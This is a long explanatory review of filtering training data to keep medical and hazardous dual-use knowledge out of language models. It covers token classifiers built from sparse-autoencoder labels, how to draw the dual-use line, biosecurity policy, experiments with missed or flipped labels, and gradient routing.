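### Labels from a sparse autoencoder

A token classifier needs millions of labelled tokens, far more than experts could label by hand, so Rathi and Radford took the labels from the inner workings of another language model.

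When a language model reads a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one helps to represent many things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the list as a combination of features from a large stock, with only a few active at once (hence "sparse"). Many features respond to a recognisable subject, so the active ones serve as a rough description of the token.

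Rathi and Radford used a published sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. It has about 16,000 features for the model's layer 31. The recipe has three steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short explanation of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the explanation was medical. After dropping features whose explanations fitted poorly, Rathi and Radford had 600 medical features, about 4% of the total.
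2. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were four or more standard deviations above their average activation.
3. They also marked any token next to a marked one if at least one medical feature was active on it, however weakly. They repeated this step until no more tokens qualified.

The second step requires two features because some features are very broad. One responds to health and medical information in general, and a token about biochemistry can activate it. Others are narrow, such as one for research data on the drug Galafold.

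The third step extends the marking from single words to phrases. In "insert the catheter", perhaps only "catheter" passes the second step. If a medical feature is weakly active on "the", the third step marks that token too, and can then mark "insert". The marking stops spreading at the first token with no active medical feature.

Rathi and Radford set these rules mostly by looking at the results. They describe the labels as noisy but give no error rate against human labels. Glarou and Jaggi required three active features per token instead of two, so the rule isn't settled even for medicine.

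### A small classifier that reads in both directions

Running a nine-billion-parameter model over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford distilled the labels into a classifier that needs less. They drew 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, from 128,000 documents. About three quarters of those documents were academic texts and the rest were web pages.

The classifier is a linear probe on top of a small language model. It multiplies each number in the model's representation of a token by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Training sets only these weights and leaves the language model unchanged. Rathi and Radford preferred a simple probe to retraining the whole model because it is less likely to learn the quirks of noisy labels.

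A token's meaning often depends on the words after it. In "The virus spread through the office network", only the end of the sentence shows that this is a computer virus. An ordinary language model reads from left to right, so its representation of "virus" contains nothing about the network. Rathi and Radford therefore trained two models, one reading in each direction, and gave the probe both representations. Each model in the final version apparently has 224 million parameters.

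They compared several language models as the basis for the probe. The table gives F1 scores on tokens from FineWeb-Edu.

| Language model under the probe | Parameters | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | 0.812 |
| Small encoder trained on FineWeb-Edu | 65 million | 0.834 |
| Two-directional pair trained on FineWeb-Edu | 2 × 61 million | 0.880 |
| Same pair, trained half on medical papers | 2 × 61 million | 0.877 |
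| Larger pair | 2 × 113 million | 0.885 |
| Final pair | 2 × 224 million | 0.894 |

The first pair beat ModernBERT-large, the encoder in the Deep Ignorance filter, by a wide margin. They have less than a third as many parameters, so the improvement doesn't come from size. Training on medical papers helped slightly on the validation set, which consists mostly of papers, but not on web text.

Training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation per parameter as running the model on it. Labelling a corpus with the final pair would therefore add about 8% to the computation needed to train a model with 1.8 billion parameters, but only about 0.15% for a model with 100 billion.

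Rathi and Radford also trained models on text filtered by each classifier, with every threshold set to mark exactly 20% of tokens. Classifiers that scored higher on the test kept more medical knowledge out of the models for the same loss of other knowledge. Chen and colleagues had found the opposite, perhaps because their test documents were synthetic, while Rathi and Radford used real web pages.

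### Why the two F1 scores are not comparable

For comparison, Rathi and Radford trained a document classifier on the same 128,000 documents, with a probe on the same final pair of models. The document classifier's F1 score was 0.941 and the token classifier's was 0.894, but the higher score doesn't mean the document classifier is better.

The token score measures agreement with the sparse autoencoder labels, while the document score measures agreement with Claude Sonnet 4, which labelled each document as a whole. A classifier that agreed with Claude on every document would get a perfect document score of 1.0 and still flag all the harmless text in the medical documents.

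The tests also count different things. Only half of the tokens in the flagged documents are medical, so the document classifier's precision is about 50% when measured in tokens. Its token F1 could be at most 0.67, even if the flagged documents contained every medical token in the corpus.

That figure can't be compared with 0.894 either, because it applies to the corpus, where medical tokens are a minority. Rathi and Radford report an accuracy of 0.89 for the token classifier, almost the same as its F1. If both figures come from the same test, about half of the test tokens must be medical. In a corpus where a tenth of the tokens are medical, a classifier with 89% recall and 89% specificity would have a precision of only 47%. The classifier's actual precision on the corpus is probably higher, since most web pages are easier to distinguish from medical text than the test documents are.

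Document scores also vary from test to test. Glarou and Jaggi's document classifier reached an F1 of only 0.78 on a random sample of FineWeb-Edu, and at the same threshold it missed 15% of medical documents. They used a different encoder and a different large model to produce the labels, so the make-up of the test set is only one possible reason for the difference.

### Comparing the classifiers by training models

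A fairer comparison is to train models on text filtered in each way. Rathi and Radford first did this with models of 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens with each classifier. They measured each model's loss on medical and biology papers. Loss is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Whenever two models had the same loss on medical papers, the one trained with token filtering had lower loss on biology papers.

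There are two ways to filter a token. Masking leaves the token in the text as context but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal skips that training too, and replaces the token with a placeholder so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences readable, but the model can still learn something from the medical words as context. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar weakness in experiments with corrupted tokens. For one kind of corruption, masking didn't reduce the damage at all, probably because later predictions still relied on the corrupted tokens.

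Rathi and Radford then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of each filter as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used for the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

The slowdown grew with model size for both methods. For the largest models, it was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal.

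Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew with roughly the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million. With a 7,000-fold slowdown, it does about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million.

The larger figure is less certain. The smallest model Rathi and Radford trained has 61 million parameters, so a comparison with a 22-million-parameter model seems to require extending the trend below the sizes they trained. The medical test text may also favour token filtering, because they used the sparse autoencoder recipe to remove unrelated tokens from it, leaving mainly the kind of token their classifier had learned to mark.

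Token and document filtering differed less on exams. Models trained with either scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, though token filtering lowered scores further on one of them and on the medical parts of MMLU. Neither noticeably affected scores in subjects outside biology and medicine.

Token filtering did much more damage than document filtering when the models had to write their own answers to common health questions. For example, when asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with document filtering gave a muddled answer about contaminated food, while the model trained with token masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

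Glarou and Jaggi's results allow an outside check. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on correct answers to exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model. A larger increase means the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer.

| Model size | Filter | Share of tokens filtered | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 521 million | Documents | 20% | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 |
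| 521 million | Tokens | 15% | +2.61 | +0.72 | +0.12 |
| 1.03 billion | Documents | 20% | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| 1.03 billion | Tokens | 20% | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |

Token filtering had about twice the effect of document filtering on both medicine and biology, while removing the same amount of text or less. Because both effects doubled, these figures don't show that token filtering is more selective. To test that, Glarou and Jaggi would have had to raise the share of documents removed until both filters did equal damage to medicine, as Rathi and Radford did in their first experiment.

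### Learning from coarse and weak labels

Sparse autoencoders may not provide labels for every subject, because a small model may lack features for difficult or specialised ones. Rathi and Radford therefore tested whether a token classifier can learn from coarser labels. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents or single sentences, then gave every token the label of its document or sentence, so the word "the" counted as a medical token in a document labelled medical.

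Probes trained this way agreed with the token labels only slightly less often than a probe trained on those labels. They were also only slightly worse as filters for models of up to 521 million parameters, though the gap widened with model size.

Word frequencies probably explain why this works. Suppose half of the training tokens come from medical documents. "The" is about equally common in both halves, so about half of its occurrences have the medical label and the probe learns a score near 0.5. "Catheter" appears almost only in medical documents and gets a score near 1. A threshold between the two scores separates the medical words from the rest, although no one labelled individual words.

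*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes a similar effect in a detector of harmful text. Its developers trained it on labels for whole passages, and it averages signals from all the tokens in each one. Without the averaging, it gave a harm score for each token with no further training. The paper gives examples of high-scoring and low-scoring tokens but does not measure the accuracy of the scores.

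A second experiment tested both kinds of classifier with labels that were wrong instead of coarse. Rathi and Radford trained weak classifiers on a pair of very small models, with 13 million parameters, using up to half of the training data. They used these classifiers to label the other half, then trained a probe on the final, much larger pair of models with only the weak labels.

The larger token classifier did better than the weak one that taught it, but the larger document classifier did consistently worse than its teacher. One possible reason is that a classifier with more examples can average out more of its teacher's random mistakes, and half of the training data has about four million labelled tokens but only 64,000 labelled documents.

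These results matter for hazardous text because experts can label documents far more quickly than tokens. A developer might train a token classifier on document labels such as WMDP's forget and retain sets. But a dangerous virology paper shares most of its vocabulary with a harmless one, whereas medical documents differ from others in much of theirs. A document's label would therefore be much weaker evidence about any single word in the virology papers.

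### From medicine to hazardous text

Rathi and Radford's classifier labels individual tokens by topic. Their definition of medicine, which includes virology and immunology but leaves out epidemiology and psychiatry, mostly follows the topics of the exams they used for testing. Marking dangerous text is harder because a protocol can be dangerous due to its quantities, temperatures and order of steps, all written in ordinary words. A sparse autoencoder may have no feature for that kind of danger.

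Other methods don't need a ready-made feature. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares how well a model trained on harmful text and a model trained on useful text predict each token. This is close to the holdout loss method that Anthropic tried on whole documents, but the paper applies its method to fine-tuning datasets, which are smaller.

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) label real dual-use text by sentence, a unit between the token and the document. They collected one group of sentences with keywords about manipulating pathogens and another with clinical keywords, then scored every sentence in WMDP's biology forget set by which group it was closer to in meaning. At their chosen threshold, 40.5% of the text counted as hazardous. The share depends on the threshold, but the result suggests that much of the text in the forget set is background material.

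Hazardous tokens are also far rarer than medical ones. If one document in a thousand is hazardous, and half the tokens in those documents are hazardous, then about one token in 2,000 is hazardous. A token classifier with 90% recall and 99.9% specificity would have a precision of about 31%.

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, and they call for tests on models with more than seven billion parameters. In the same paper, they experiment with deliberately flipped labels and with very low thresholds, but only on models of at most 521 million parameters.

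A more basic limit is that the labels mark knowledge of a subject, while a developer wants to find the text that gives a model a capability. The two only partly overlap. A chemistry textbook might improve a model's medical reasoning without containing any medical tokens, and a medical token in an advertisement might teach it nothing. Rathi and Radford suggest choosing text by its measured influence on a capability instead.

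Influence is hard to measure, however. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes an experiment on 25,000 fine-tuning documents. The experimenters ranked the documents by their estimated influence on a behaviour, removed the top 10% and retrained the model. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing the same number of documents at random.

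## Where each classifier draws the dual-use line

Rathi and Radford could take their definition of medicine from the topics of medical exams. Dangerous text has no agreed syllabus, so developers have chosen different rules for deciding which dual-use documents to flag:

- By topic: flag everything on a subject, as RedSage and Primus did with cybersecurity.
- By intent: flag a page that promotes a harm or helps people to commit it, and keep one that discusses the harm neutrally. Mendu and colleagues use this rule.
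- By a written list of harms: flag text that violates a constitution, as Chen and colleagues did for CBRN weapons.
- By likeness: flag text that resembles papers experts have selected, as O'Brien and colleagues did with WMDP's biology papers.

### Three harmless documents under four rules

Three invented documents show how much the rules differ. The first is a city health department's page on a COVID-19 outbreak, with case counts, symptoms and vaccination clinic hours. The second is a review article comparing influenza vaccine production in eggs and in cell cultures. The third is a beginner's security exercise in which students look for a weak password on a practice computer their teacher has set up. The table gives the most likely labels under the published rules, assuming the topic classifiers cover infectious disease and cybersecurity.

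| Document | Topic | Intent | Written list (CBRN) | Likeness (biology papers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak page | Flagged | Safe | Not flagged | Uncertain |
| Vaccine review | Flagged | Safe | Probably not flagged | Flagged |
| Security exercise | Flagged | Topical, so kept | Not flagged | Not flagged |

The topic rule flags all three because it depends only on a page's subject. It is also the easiest rule to check, since a reviewer can tell that a page is about infectious disease without knowing anything about weapons.

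The rules differ most clearly on the vaccine review. It falls outside Mendu and colleagues' five harms, and a constitution that bans help with weapons would presumably allow it. But it shares its vocabulary with the virology papers in WMDP's forget set, and "inactivated vaccine" is on the Deep Ignorance word list.

The likeness rule and the classifier built on it may disagree about the outbreak page. The page contains no laboratory science and doesn't resemble the forget papers, so the rule wouldn't flag it, but O'Brien and colleagues report that non-technical pages about COVID were a common source of false positives for the classifier.

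Whether a classifier flags the security exercise depends mostly on which hazards it covers. A constitution about CBRN weapons doesn't cover hacking, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier not to flag hacking text. A classifier built the same way from WMDP's cybersecurity passages might well flag the exercise, because those passages had to contain usable steps.

The intent rule and the written list give the same results for these three documents, but they can differ on research papers. To warn others, scientists might explain in full how they made a pathogen more dangerous. Their paper would be at most topical under the intent rule, but a classifier whose constitution bans those details would flag it.

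### How borderline text is settled

For its filter, Deep Ignorance prompted Llama to flag borderline pages and to lean towards flagging technical text about COVID. A page counted as hazardous if it matched any one category on a list. Llama had to answer with only a label, so its answers don't record which pages were borderline or which category they matched.

O'Brien and colleagues did not try to decide where the dual-use line should be. They warn that a careful boundary for a real product usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit.

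Mendu and colleagues' two experts refined their guidelines after discussing disagreements. This gives later annotators reasons they can follow, but it is practical only for a few hundred pages. Chen and colleagues used the classifier's threshold to draw the dual-use line, and a developer can adjust it to suit the model's use.

A threshold implies a judgement about costs. Suppose that missing a hazardous document is r times as costly as removing a harmless one. If a document has probability p of being hazardous, the expected cost of keeping it is p × r and the expected cost of removing it is 1 − p. Removal is the cheaper choice when

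p > 1 / (1 + r)

With a threshold t, a missed document therefore counts as r = (1 − t) / t times as bad as a wrongly removed one. At 0.5, the two errors count equally. At the Deep Ignorance threshold of 0.0105, a missed document is about 94 times as bad as a wrongly removed one. At Anthropic's threshold of 0.939, a wrongly removed document is about 15 times as bad as a missed one. These ratios hold only if the scores are accurate probabilities, which neither group has shown, so the two groups may not have valued the errors so differently. The ratios still show how much the choice of threshold can affect whether the same doubtful page is removed.

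### The case for withholding the criteria

O'Brien and colleagues redacted the dangerous categories and the examples from their published prompts. They also note that the WMDP team did not share its keyword list or reveal which paper each biology question came from. Chen and colleagues refer readers to an example constitution in an earlier Anthropic paper, but their post doesn't include the CBRN constitution they used.

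The best argument for keeping a good labelling prompt secret is that anyone with a capable model and a public web corpus could use it to collect the documents the developer wanted to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that gathering high-quality text may become the main obstacle to retraining a filtered model on dangerous material. A detailed prompt would make that text easier to gather, and publishing the removed documents would make it easier still.

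Because the list is redacted, outsiders can't tell whether a questionable removal reflects a bad definition or a bad classifier. For example, the Deep Ignorance filter removed an abstract on gene regulation in hepatitis B patients. This was a classifier error unless the list covers research of that kind, in which case critics should question the list instead.

Secrecy also makes it hard to learn from failures. In their review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They add that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often don't report how much data they filtered or how much computing power they used to do it. Some of this secrecy is commercial and unrelated to weapons.

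The argument about reuse applies to detailed criteria, worked examples and removed documents. It is much weaker for general headings, since WMDP's six biology topics are already public, and it doesn't apply to error rates or to the rule for borderline text. Developers could publish those and let outside specialists check the rest under supervision. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this for biological data, a trusted research environment in which approved researchers run their code where the data is held and take out only results that pass a check. This would also let specialists measure a classifier's errors without taking a copy of the flagged text.

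### Why a list of agents is not a list of documents

Governments drew dual-use lines long before developers began filtering training data. The US select agent list names pathogens and toxins that a laboratory may hold only if it registers with the government. The Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, keeps common lists of pathogens, toxins, chemical ingredients and equipment whose export its members control. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, from those with few uses outside weapons to those that industry makes in large quantities.

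These lists control physical things. An inspector can check whether a freezer contains a listed bacterium, and the bacterium itself is dangerous. But a document that names the bacterium may be harmless, such as a veterinary leaflet, court report or history lesson. A hazardous document may also name no listed agent, for instance if it teaches a general laboratory technique or demonstrates one on a harmless relative of a listed agent.

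Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 150 hazardous ones, and 100 of those name a listed agent, as do 9,900 harmless documents. A filter that flags every document naming a listed agent would have 1% precision and 67% recall. Adding names to the list would raise recall only for hazardous documents that use those names, and would flag more harmless text. Anthropic's list of CBRN names likewise added little to its trained classifier.

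The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose, so a toxic chemical can count as a weapon even if it isn't on the treaty's schedules. But purpose is even harder to infer from a web page than from a factory's records.

### The US policy of 2026

American research policy has also shifted from a list-based to a risk-based approach, according to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), which replaces the 2024 policy on dual-use research. The new policy leaves the select agent rules and export controls in force.

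The policy covers any biological agent that can cause harm, and defines dangerous research by seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, making it resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes if it could also have serious consequences for society. If it is unclear whether a project meets the definition, an independent body reviews it, normally within 90 days. A pretraining filter has no comparable step for doubtful documents unless its developer sends them to human reviewers.

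Outcomes are a better starting point for a labelling prompt than names, because they describe what makes research dangerous. But the policy relies on experts to read a research plan and judge what an experiment is likely to produce. A web page seldom includes a research plan, and a page that teaches a well-known method involves no new experiment.

The policy has little to do with text. It mostly exempts purely computational research, but not plans to create an agent designed on a computer. Scientists must consider risks from information when they assess a project, and journals "could consider" stricter review of some manuscripts. The policy does not require anyone to label or remove documents already on the web.

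The policy's practical effect was still unsettled in late 2026. Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance to research institutions, and some other requirements are due in mid-January 2027. An earlier suspension of possibly dangerous research continues until the guidance and the review system are in place. A Chinese news report, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), says that 40 projects have been suspended since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. It quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of stricter rules, who fears that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. The same uncertainty would affect a classifier that used the policy's wording.

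### Biosecurity data levels

One proposal does classify data by what an AI model could learn from it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes five biosecurity data levels (BDLs), with tighter access at each successive level. The paper on pathogen data gives the details.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
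| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited users |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and severity, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
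| BDL-4 | Changes that strengthen such traits, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky. Some make their best guess and leave out viral data.

The evidence for the levels comes from models trained on biological sequences. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 excluded certain viral data, and both models did worse on tasks about those viruses. When researchers further trained Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting unseen sequences from such viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does matter more than its sequence alone. They acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need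 revision if models can generalise well enough from such data.

The proposal covers only newly created data. Researchers know which virus they will study and what they will measure, so they can assign a level before collecting anything, without a classifier. None of the listed data types is ordinary prose, so both the vaccine review and a dangerous protocol on a web page would apparently be BDL-0. The levels could therefore complement a text classifier but not supply its labels.

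Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little to local judgement. They criticise earlier policies for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, yet they use the same phrase in their own levels to describe what a model could learn. To make the levels more objective, they propose an independent board that would specify virus families, data types and quantities. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal.

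Another objection is that restricting data could slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, considers how the levels would have worked early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. That helps once officials have recognised the outbreak, but the first few sequences may arrive before then.

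### Biology, cybersecurity and chemistry

Classifiers can partly separate hazardous biology from benign biology. Much of the hazardous knowledge consists of precise facts in specialised papers, and the Deep Ignorance results suggest that a classifier can find a large share of it by vocabulary. In a review, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work for entire scientific domains but less well for niche topics within them. Casper and O'Brien also led the Deep Ignorance study, so their review is not an independent judgement of it.

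Besides its target, filtering mainly damages knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Chen and colleagues saw this in chemistry and biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with medical text, filtering damaged biology about a third as much as medicine, and it did very little damage to other subjects. Separating virology from history is therefore much easier than separating dangerous virology from the rest of virology.

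Cybersecurity text is easy to distinguish from other topics, but text about attack is hard to separate from text about defence because the same description of a software flaw can help a defender repair it or an attacker exploit it. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can limit a model's offensive hacking skills while preserving its defensive ones. A classifier such as RedSecureBERT may label the two kinds of text differently, but a model could still learn much of what an attacker needs from defensive text and ordinary programming.

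Anthropic and AE Studio trained a model that kept virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in separate, removable modules. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as never training on it, and general performance did not fall. This suggests that cybersecurity knowledge can be removed as a whole, but the model would lose defensive knowledge too. The tests measured how well the model predicted text, not how well it could attack or defend a system.

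Chemistry has had the least public work. Chen and colleagues' classifier covers chemical weapons, but they give no separate results for them. WMDP has chemistry questions but no chemistry forget set to train a classifier on. O'Brien and colleagues used chemistry documents as examples of text to keep, which was reasonable for a biology filter, but their results therefore provide no evidence about chemical hazards. Separating hazardous chemistry from benign chemistry may be difficult, since industry uses many of the same reactions and ingredients as a weapons maker would. Nobody can measure how difficult it is without a public test set of chemistry documents labelled by specialists.

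### Can dangerous capabilities be separated at all?

Anthropic raises the more general problem that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. A dangerous task takes general skill as well as specific facts. A model learns to plan experiments, read papers and find errors from harmless text, which no hazard classifier should flag. A strong enough model might then work out the facts that were filtered out from related ones. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred knowledge only implicit in their training data, and ask whether unsafe capabilities could emerge from text that passed a filter.

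O'Brien and colleagues' results support part of this argument. Their filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when the prompt supplied it, so filtering had removed facts but not the ability to apply them.

One reply is that many important facts can't be worked out. Laboratory results often surprise even specialists, and a model that has never read them may have no way to deduce them. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that toxicity is harder to filter out because it doesn't require precise knowledge.

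Another reply is that a filter can be useful without cleanly separating hazardous content from harmless content. Someone who has to find the missing documents and give them to the model has more work to do than someone who only has to ask. A developer can also accept a coarse line, remove a whole topic, and give vetted specialists a version of the model that includes it. Removable modules are meant to make this practical. However, this draws the line by topic rather than by danger, so ordinary users lose the topic's harmless material too.

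There is limited evidence on whether larger models are better at working out a subject that has been removed. Anthropic found that the difference between keeping a module and deleting it widened with size in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, whereas it should narrow if larger models were better at this. But the most capable models are far larger and reason at length before they answer. A direct test would train such a model on filtered text, then compare its answers to questions it could work out from the remaining documents with its answers to those it could not.

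## Experiments that vary how many documents are missed

A model might infer a filtered subject from related text, but it can also learn it directly from documents the classifier missed. Nobody knows how many such documents a real corpus contains, so several groups have set the miss rate themselves by hiding labels or changing them at random.

### Spanish stories without labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained 64-million-parameter models on simple children's stories in English and Spanish. They wanted a model that knew English but no Spanish. A language model had produced the Spanish stories by translating English ones, so the researchers knew the language of every story. They hid the labels of a chosen share of the Spanish stories, so the filter left those stories in the training text. This share is the miss rate, which equals one minus recall.

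Filtering quickly lost its effect, with the model becoming much better at predicting Spanish as soon as a few Spanish stories got through. This is partly because even a small share of the Spanish text is a large amount. The collection has 718 million Spanish tokens, so a filter that misses 1% of them leaves 7.2 million, about as much text as several dozen novels, and one that misses 20% leaves 144 million.

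Spanish made up about 61% of this corpus, whereas hazardous text is rare. If 0.1% of a corpus of the same size were hazardous, it would contain 1.2 million tokens of hazardous text, a sixth of the Spanish that the 1% miss rate left in. The experiment shows that high recall doesn't guarantee that a model stays ignorant of the filtered content, but its percentages don't apply to weapons.

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They labeled each article with the topic that Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. The miss rate is unknown, but it can't be zero, because an article on a drug or a river may explain a lot of biology.

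The researchers compared a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, with a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. They estimated how much compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict each kind of text as well as each filtered model did. For biology, the estimate was 5% of the full training compute with the weak filter and 4% with the strict one.

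The strict filter removed three more subjects for a small gain. On those neighbouring subjects, the equivalent compute fell from 93% to 33%. Some of the remaining 4% probably reflects general English, which helps a model predict any article, so no filter could bring the figure to zero. Both filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on history, culture and geography, because they trained for the same number of steps on data with a larger share of such text.

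### Flipped labels

Rathi and Radford added errors to the labels from their medical token classifier. They flipped a random share of them, from medical to non-medical and the reverse, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, so flipping a share r of its labels gives

error rate = 0.11 × (1 − r) + 0.89 × r = 0.11 + 0.78r

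Flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this caused most of the drop in the compute slowdown, and further errors had less and less effect. Rathi and Radford describe the relationship as a power law, which means that each doubling of the error rate divides the slowdown by the same factor. If that factor were 10, a slowdown of 1,000 would fall to 100 and then to 10, so the first doubling would reduce it by 900 and the second by only 90.

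Flipping labels produces false positives as well as misses. If a classifier marks 20% of tokens as medical, flipping 5% of its labels unmarks 1% of all tokens and wrongly marks another 4%. The model's better performance on medicine presumably comes from the 1% that were unmarked.

Random misses also differ from a real classifier's because they leave a small sample of every part of medicine in the training text. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as forum posts or documents in plain language, and may leave one topic almost complete. A model trained on what remains could do well on questions about that topic and still have a poor average score on medicine.

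In a related experiment, Rathi and Radford turned the filter on partway through training, so the model saw all the medical text up to that point. Waiting until 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective. A developer who filters only the last phase of training should therefore expect much weaker results.

### A lower threshold and a larger model

Rathi and Radford suggest compensating for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold until it catches nearly all the target text, even if it also removes most of the harmless text. A large enough model could still learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text.

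Suppose a very low threshold removes 99.9% of the hazardous text and 80% of the harmless text. If the corpus originally had one hazardous document for every 1,000 harmless ones, it would now have one for every 200,000. A developer who started with five times as much raw text would end up with the original amount of harmless text but only 0.5% of the original amount of hazardous text.

Stricter filtering made every model in the experiments worse overall, although it gave a better balance between ignorance of medicine and knowledge of other subjects as models grew. The experiments again used models of up to 521 million parameters. Few developers of large models have five times as much good text in reserve. Most of the harmless text they lose also comes from the subjects closest to the hazard.

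The evidence for this remedy is also indirect, because Rathi and Radford varied the threshold of their best classifier rather than a bad one. A lower threshold recovers only the missed documents that scored just below the old threshold. It can't recover a document that the classifier gave a very low score, or one that never reached the classifier because a word list screened it out first, as in Deep Ignorance.

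### How gradient routing works

Another approach is to accept that the classifier will miss some documents and to control where in the network the model stores what it learns from them. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to do this. In ordinary training, a model predicts the next token, and an algorithm computes the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, and adjusts all the parameters accordingly. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes depending on the text's label.

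Shilov and colleagues use a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM), which works as follows:

1. Before training, they reserve a small part of each layer for the target subject. In the Spanish experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads (units that relate tokens to each other) and 64 of 2,048 hidden units.
2. When the text has a target label, the whole network makes the prediction but only the reserved part changes.
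3. When the text is known to be harmless, they switch the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. On all other text, including any missed documents, the whole network predicts and changes as usual.
5. After training, they set the reserved part to zero, which removes what it learned.

By step 4, the reserved part has already learned from the labelled examples, so it contributes much of the prediction when an unlabelled Spanish story comes up. Most of the further learning happens there too, although a missed document can still change any part of the network, as it can when a filter misses it. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

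In one experiment on a model with 303 million parameters, researchers routed the learning from a single word, "California", to one position in the model's internal representation. After training, that position was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed those words.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly Spanish and English test stories would change each part of a trained network if nothing were blocked. Spanish stories would mostly change the reserved part, and English stories mostly the rest. However, both would change the rest by similar amounts, so the size of the changes can't fully explain why so little Spanish ends up there.

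### How much SGTM tolerates, and its cost

To compare SGTM with filtering, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories and varying amounts of Spanish. They then found how much Spanish an ordinary model needed to be as good at the language as an SGTM model with its reserved part removed. They define leakage as this amount divided by the number of missed tokens. For a filter, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns from every missed token in the ordinary way. For SGTM, it was between 0.005 and 0.02 at miss rates of up to 40%.

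| Spanish missed | Spanish tokens a filter leaves | Equivalent tokens with SGTM |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.2 million | 0.04 to 0.14 million |
| 20% | 144 million | 0.97 million |
| 40% | 287 million | 1.4 to 5.7 million |

A model trained with SGTM on labels that missed 20% of the Spanish knew about as much Spanish as one trained with a filter that missed 0.13%. Even with 40% missed, SGTM did better than a filter that missed 1%. If the labels are perfect, SGTM has no such advantage.

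SGTM makes the model learn everything else more slowly. At a miss rate of 1%, the SGTM model was about as good at English as the filtered model was after 80% of its training. Cloud and colleagues' earlier version had a similar drawback, which the Alignment Forum post *Gradient Routing* describes as an "alignment tax" on the text the model is supposed to learn.

On Wikipedia, the equivalent compute for biology was 1% with SGTM and 4% with the strict filter. For the neighbouring subjects, SGTM's figure was 62%, between the values for the two filters. SGTM thus removed more knowledge of biology than strict filtering did, while preserving more of medicine and chemistry. For general knowledge, Shilov and colleagues report a compute penalty of 5% in one place and 6% in another. Results were similar when they removed military topics instead of biology.

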